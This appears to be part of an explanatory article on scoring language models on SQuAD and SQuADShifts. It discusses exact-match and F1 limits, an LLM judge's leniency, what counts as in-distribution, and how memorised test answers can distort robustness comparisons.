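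Sekharan and colleagues give an example from a passage about the traveling salesman problem, the task of finding a short route through a set of cities. A model might answer "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan". One reference answer begins "a round trip through all sites in Milan" and continues "whose total length is at most 10 km". The two descriptions mean the same thing, but exact match is 0. After removal of articles, the prediction has 13 words, the reference has 15, and they share 8. Precision is 8/13 and recall is 8/15, so

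$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 8}{13+15} = 0.571$$

or 57.1 out of 100, and neither of the other two reference answers gives a better match.

To measure how often this happens, the team had another language model, gpt-6-luna, judge the answers that failed exact match. In one test, it compared each answer with the references. In another, the team gave it the passage and question instead of the references, and it judged whether the passage fully supported the answer. The table covers the answerable questions and counts a score of at least 0.95 out of 1 as acceptance.

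| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 3,937 | 4,220 |
| Answers that failed exact match | 888 | 599 |
| Of these, same meaning as a reference | 315 | 247 |
| Of these, supported by the passage | 846 | 563 |
| Exact matches plus supported answers | 4,783 | 4,783 |

Gemini leads by 5.7 points on exact match, but when answers supported by the passage also count, both models total 95.9 percent of the answerable questions. If the judge is right, nearly all of Gemini's lead comes from wording closer to the references. Under the stricter comparison with the references, Gemini still leads by 4.3 points. The two results differ mainly because an answer can contain more or less detail than a reference and still be supported by the passage.

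The judge may accept too many answers, though. It also accepted over 90 percent of the two models' answers to questions labeled unanswerable. Either many of those labels are wrong, or the judge accepts answers that it should reject. Sekharan and colleagues did not have people check its decisions, and they call its scores diagnostic rather than a measure of correctness. The 95.9 percent is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate.

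Their own "F1" can't be compared with the F1 scores on SQuADShifts, because it is calculated from counts of correctly and incorrectly handled questions, with no credit for shared words. Older scores for language models aren't always a good guide either. Sekharan and colleagues cite a test in which gpt-3.5-turbo scored 44.4 exact match and 67 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, below a BiDAF model from several years earlier. The gap between its two scores suggests that many of its answers overlapped with the references without matching them.

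On SQuADShifts, the scoring problem could also distort the comparison between sources. Human readers' exact match was 83.7 on New-Wiki and 80.1 on Amazon, although their F1 barely changed, so exact match may penalize correct answers slightly more often on Amazon reviews than on Wikipedia. A language model that rephrases freely could show a large drop on Amazon for this reason alone.

Replacing F1 with a judge would reduce that problem, but the judge would hide a real loss if it graded answers about informal reviews more leniently than answers about encyclopedia articles. People would need to check a sample of its decisions on each kind of text. It would also help to score the human readers' answers with the same judge. If their scores also differed between sources, the difference would probably come from the scoring.

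### What counts as in-distribution?

SQuAD is in-distribution for models such as BiDAF and BERT, which were trained for question answering on its training set. The distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is slightly less clear for BERT, because it was also pretrained on a large amount of other text.

A prompted language model may never have been trained specifically on SQuAD. Its training data probably includes encyclopedia articles, news, forum posts and reviews, along with questions and answers in many forms. For such a model, SQuAD is just another test set. But its developers may have included SQuAD's public training questions in the data without saying so, in which case the model was partly trained for SQuAD.

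Effective robustness is harder to interpret as a result. A language model's distance from the old trend between SQuAD and Amazon scores might reflect a lower SQuAD score due to unfamiliar answering conventions, experience with reviews, or a real ability to handle new kinds of text. People usually mean only the last of these by robustness.

Comparing a model's scores on New-Wiki and Amazon is still informative, because people score about the same on both. Whatever the model was trained on, a much lower score on Amazon would show that something about the reviews is difficult for it but not for people, provided that the scoring is equally fair to both sets and the answers haven't leaked.

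### Public test sets and memorized answers

Miller and colleagues released all four test sets online in 2020, with answers. Developers had submitted the leaderboard models earlier, so none of those models could have trained on the test sets, but a language model trained on web text collected after 2020 could have. The passages are even more likely to be in such a model's training data, because they come from public articles, posts and reviews from 2016 or earlier.

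Training on a test passage is a milder problem than training on its questions and answers. It exposes the model to the passage's vocabulary and topic, which may be a fair advantage if the training data also covers the text the model will process in use. Memorizing the answers lets a model score well without using the passage.

Memorization could also make a model look robust. Suppose a model has memorized a share $m$ of the answers on both SQuAD and Amazon, and answers the other questions as well as before. If memorization is equally common among easy and hard questions, a score $s$ rises to $s + m(100-s)$. For original scores $x$ and $y$, the gap becomes

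$$(1-m)(x-y)$$

If a model that would otherwise score 92 on SQuAD and 80 on a new test set has memorized 30 percent of the answers in each, its scores rise to 94.4 and 86.0, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 8.4. If only SQuAD's answers had leaked, the gap would grow. SQuAD's development questions have been public since 2016 and are much better known than the new ones, so they may well have leaked more often.

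One way to check for memorization is to ask the questions without the passages. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports this test for four models from OLMo, a family of open language models. The models answered 2.4 to 5.8 percent of SQuAD 1.1 questions correctly. They scored 52 to 56 percent on SQuAD 2.0, but the prompt allowed "unanswerable" as a response, so a model could get about half of the questions right by always choosing it.

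The SQuAD 1.1 figures suggest that these particular models have memorized few of the answers, though larger models may have memorized more. The test can also overestimate or underestimate memorization. One question in the NYT set is "How many kids did Robert F. Kennedy have?" The answer is 11, which a model could have learned from any biography. Another asks which sport the author believes his family could fill a team for. The answer is baseball, and someone who hasn't seen the passage could only guess. A correct answer to the second question is better evidence of memorization, but still not proof. A model might also recall an answer only when given the passage, and the test would miss that.

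The same brief search found no comparable test on the SQuADShifts questions, so the extent of any leak is unknown. It would be safer to test current models on newly collected articles, posts and reviews, with workers writing questions under the same procedure and the answers kept private until after the test. Comparing scores on old and new questions from the same source would also give an estimate of memorization, as the newly written arithmetic problems did for GSM8k.
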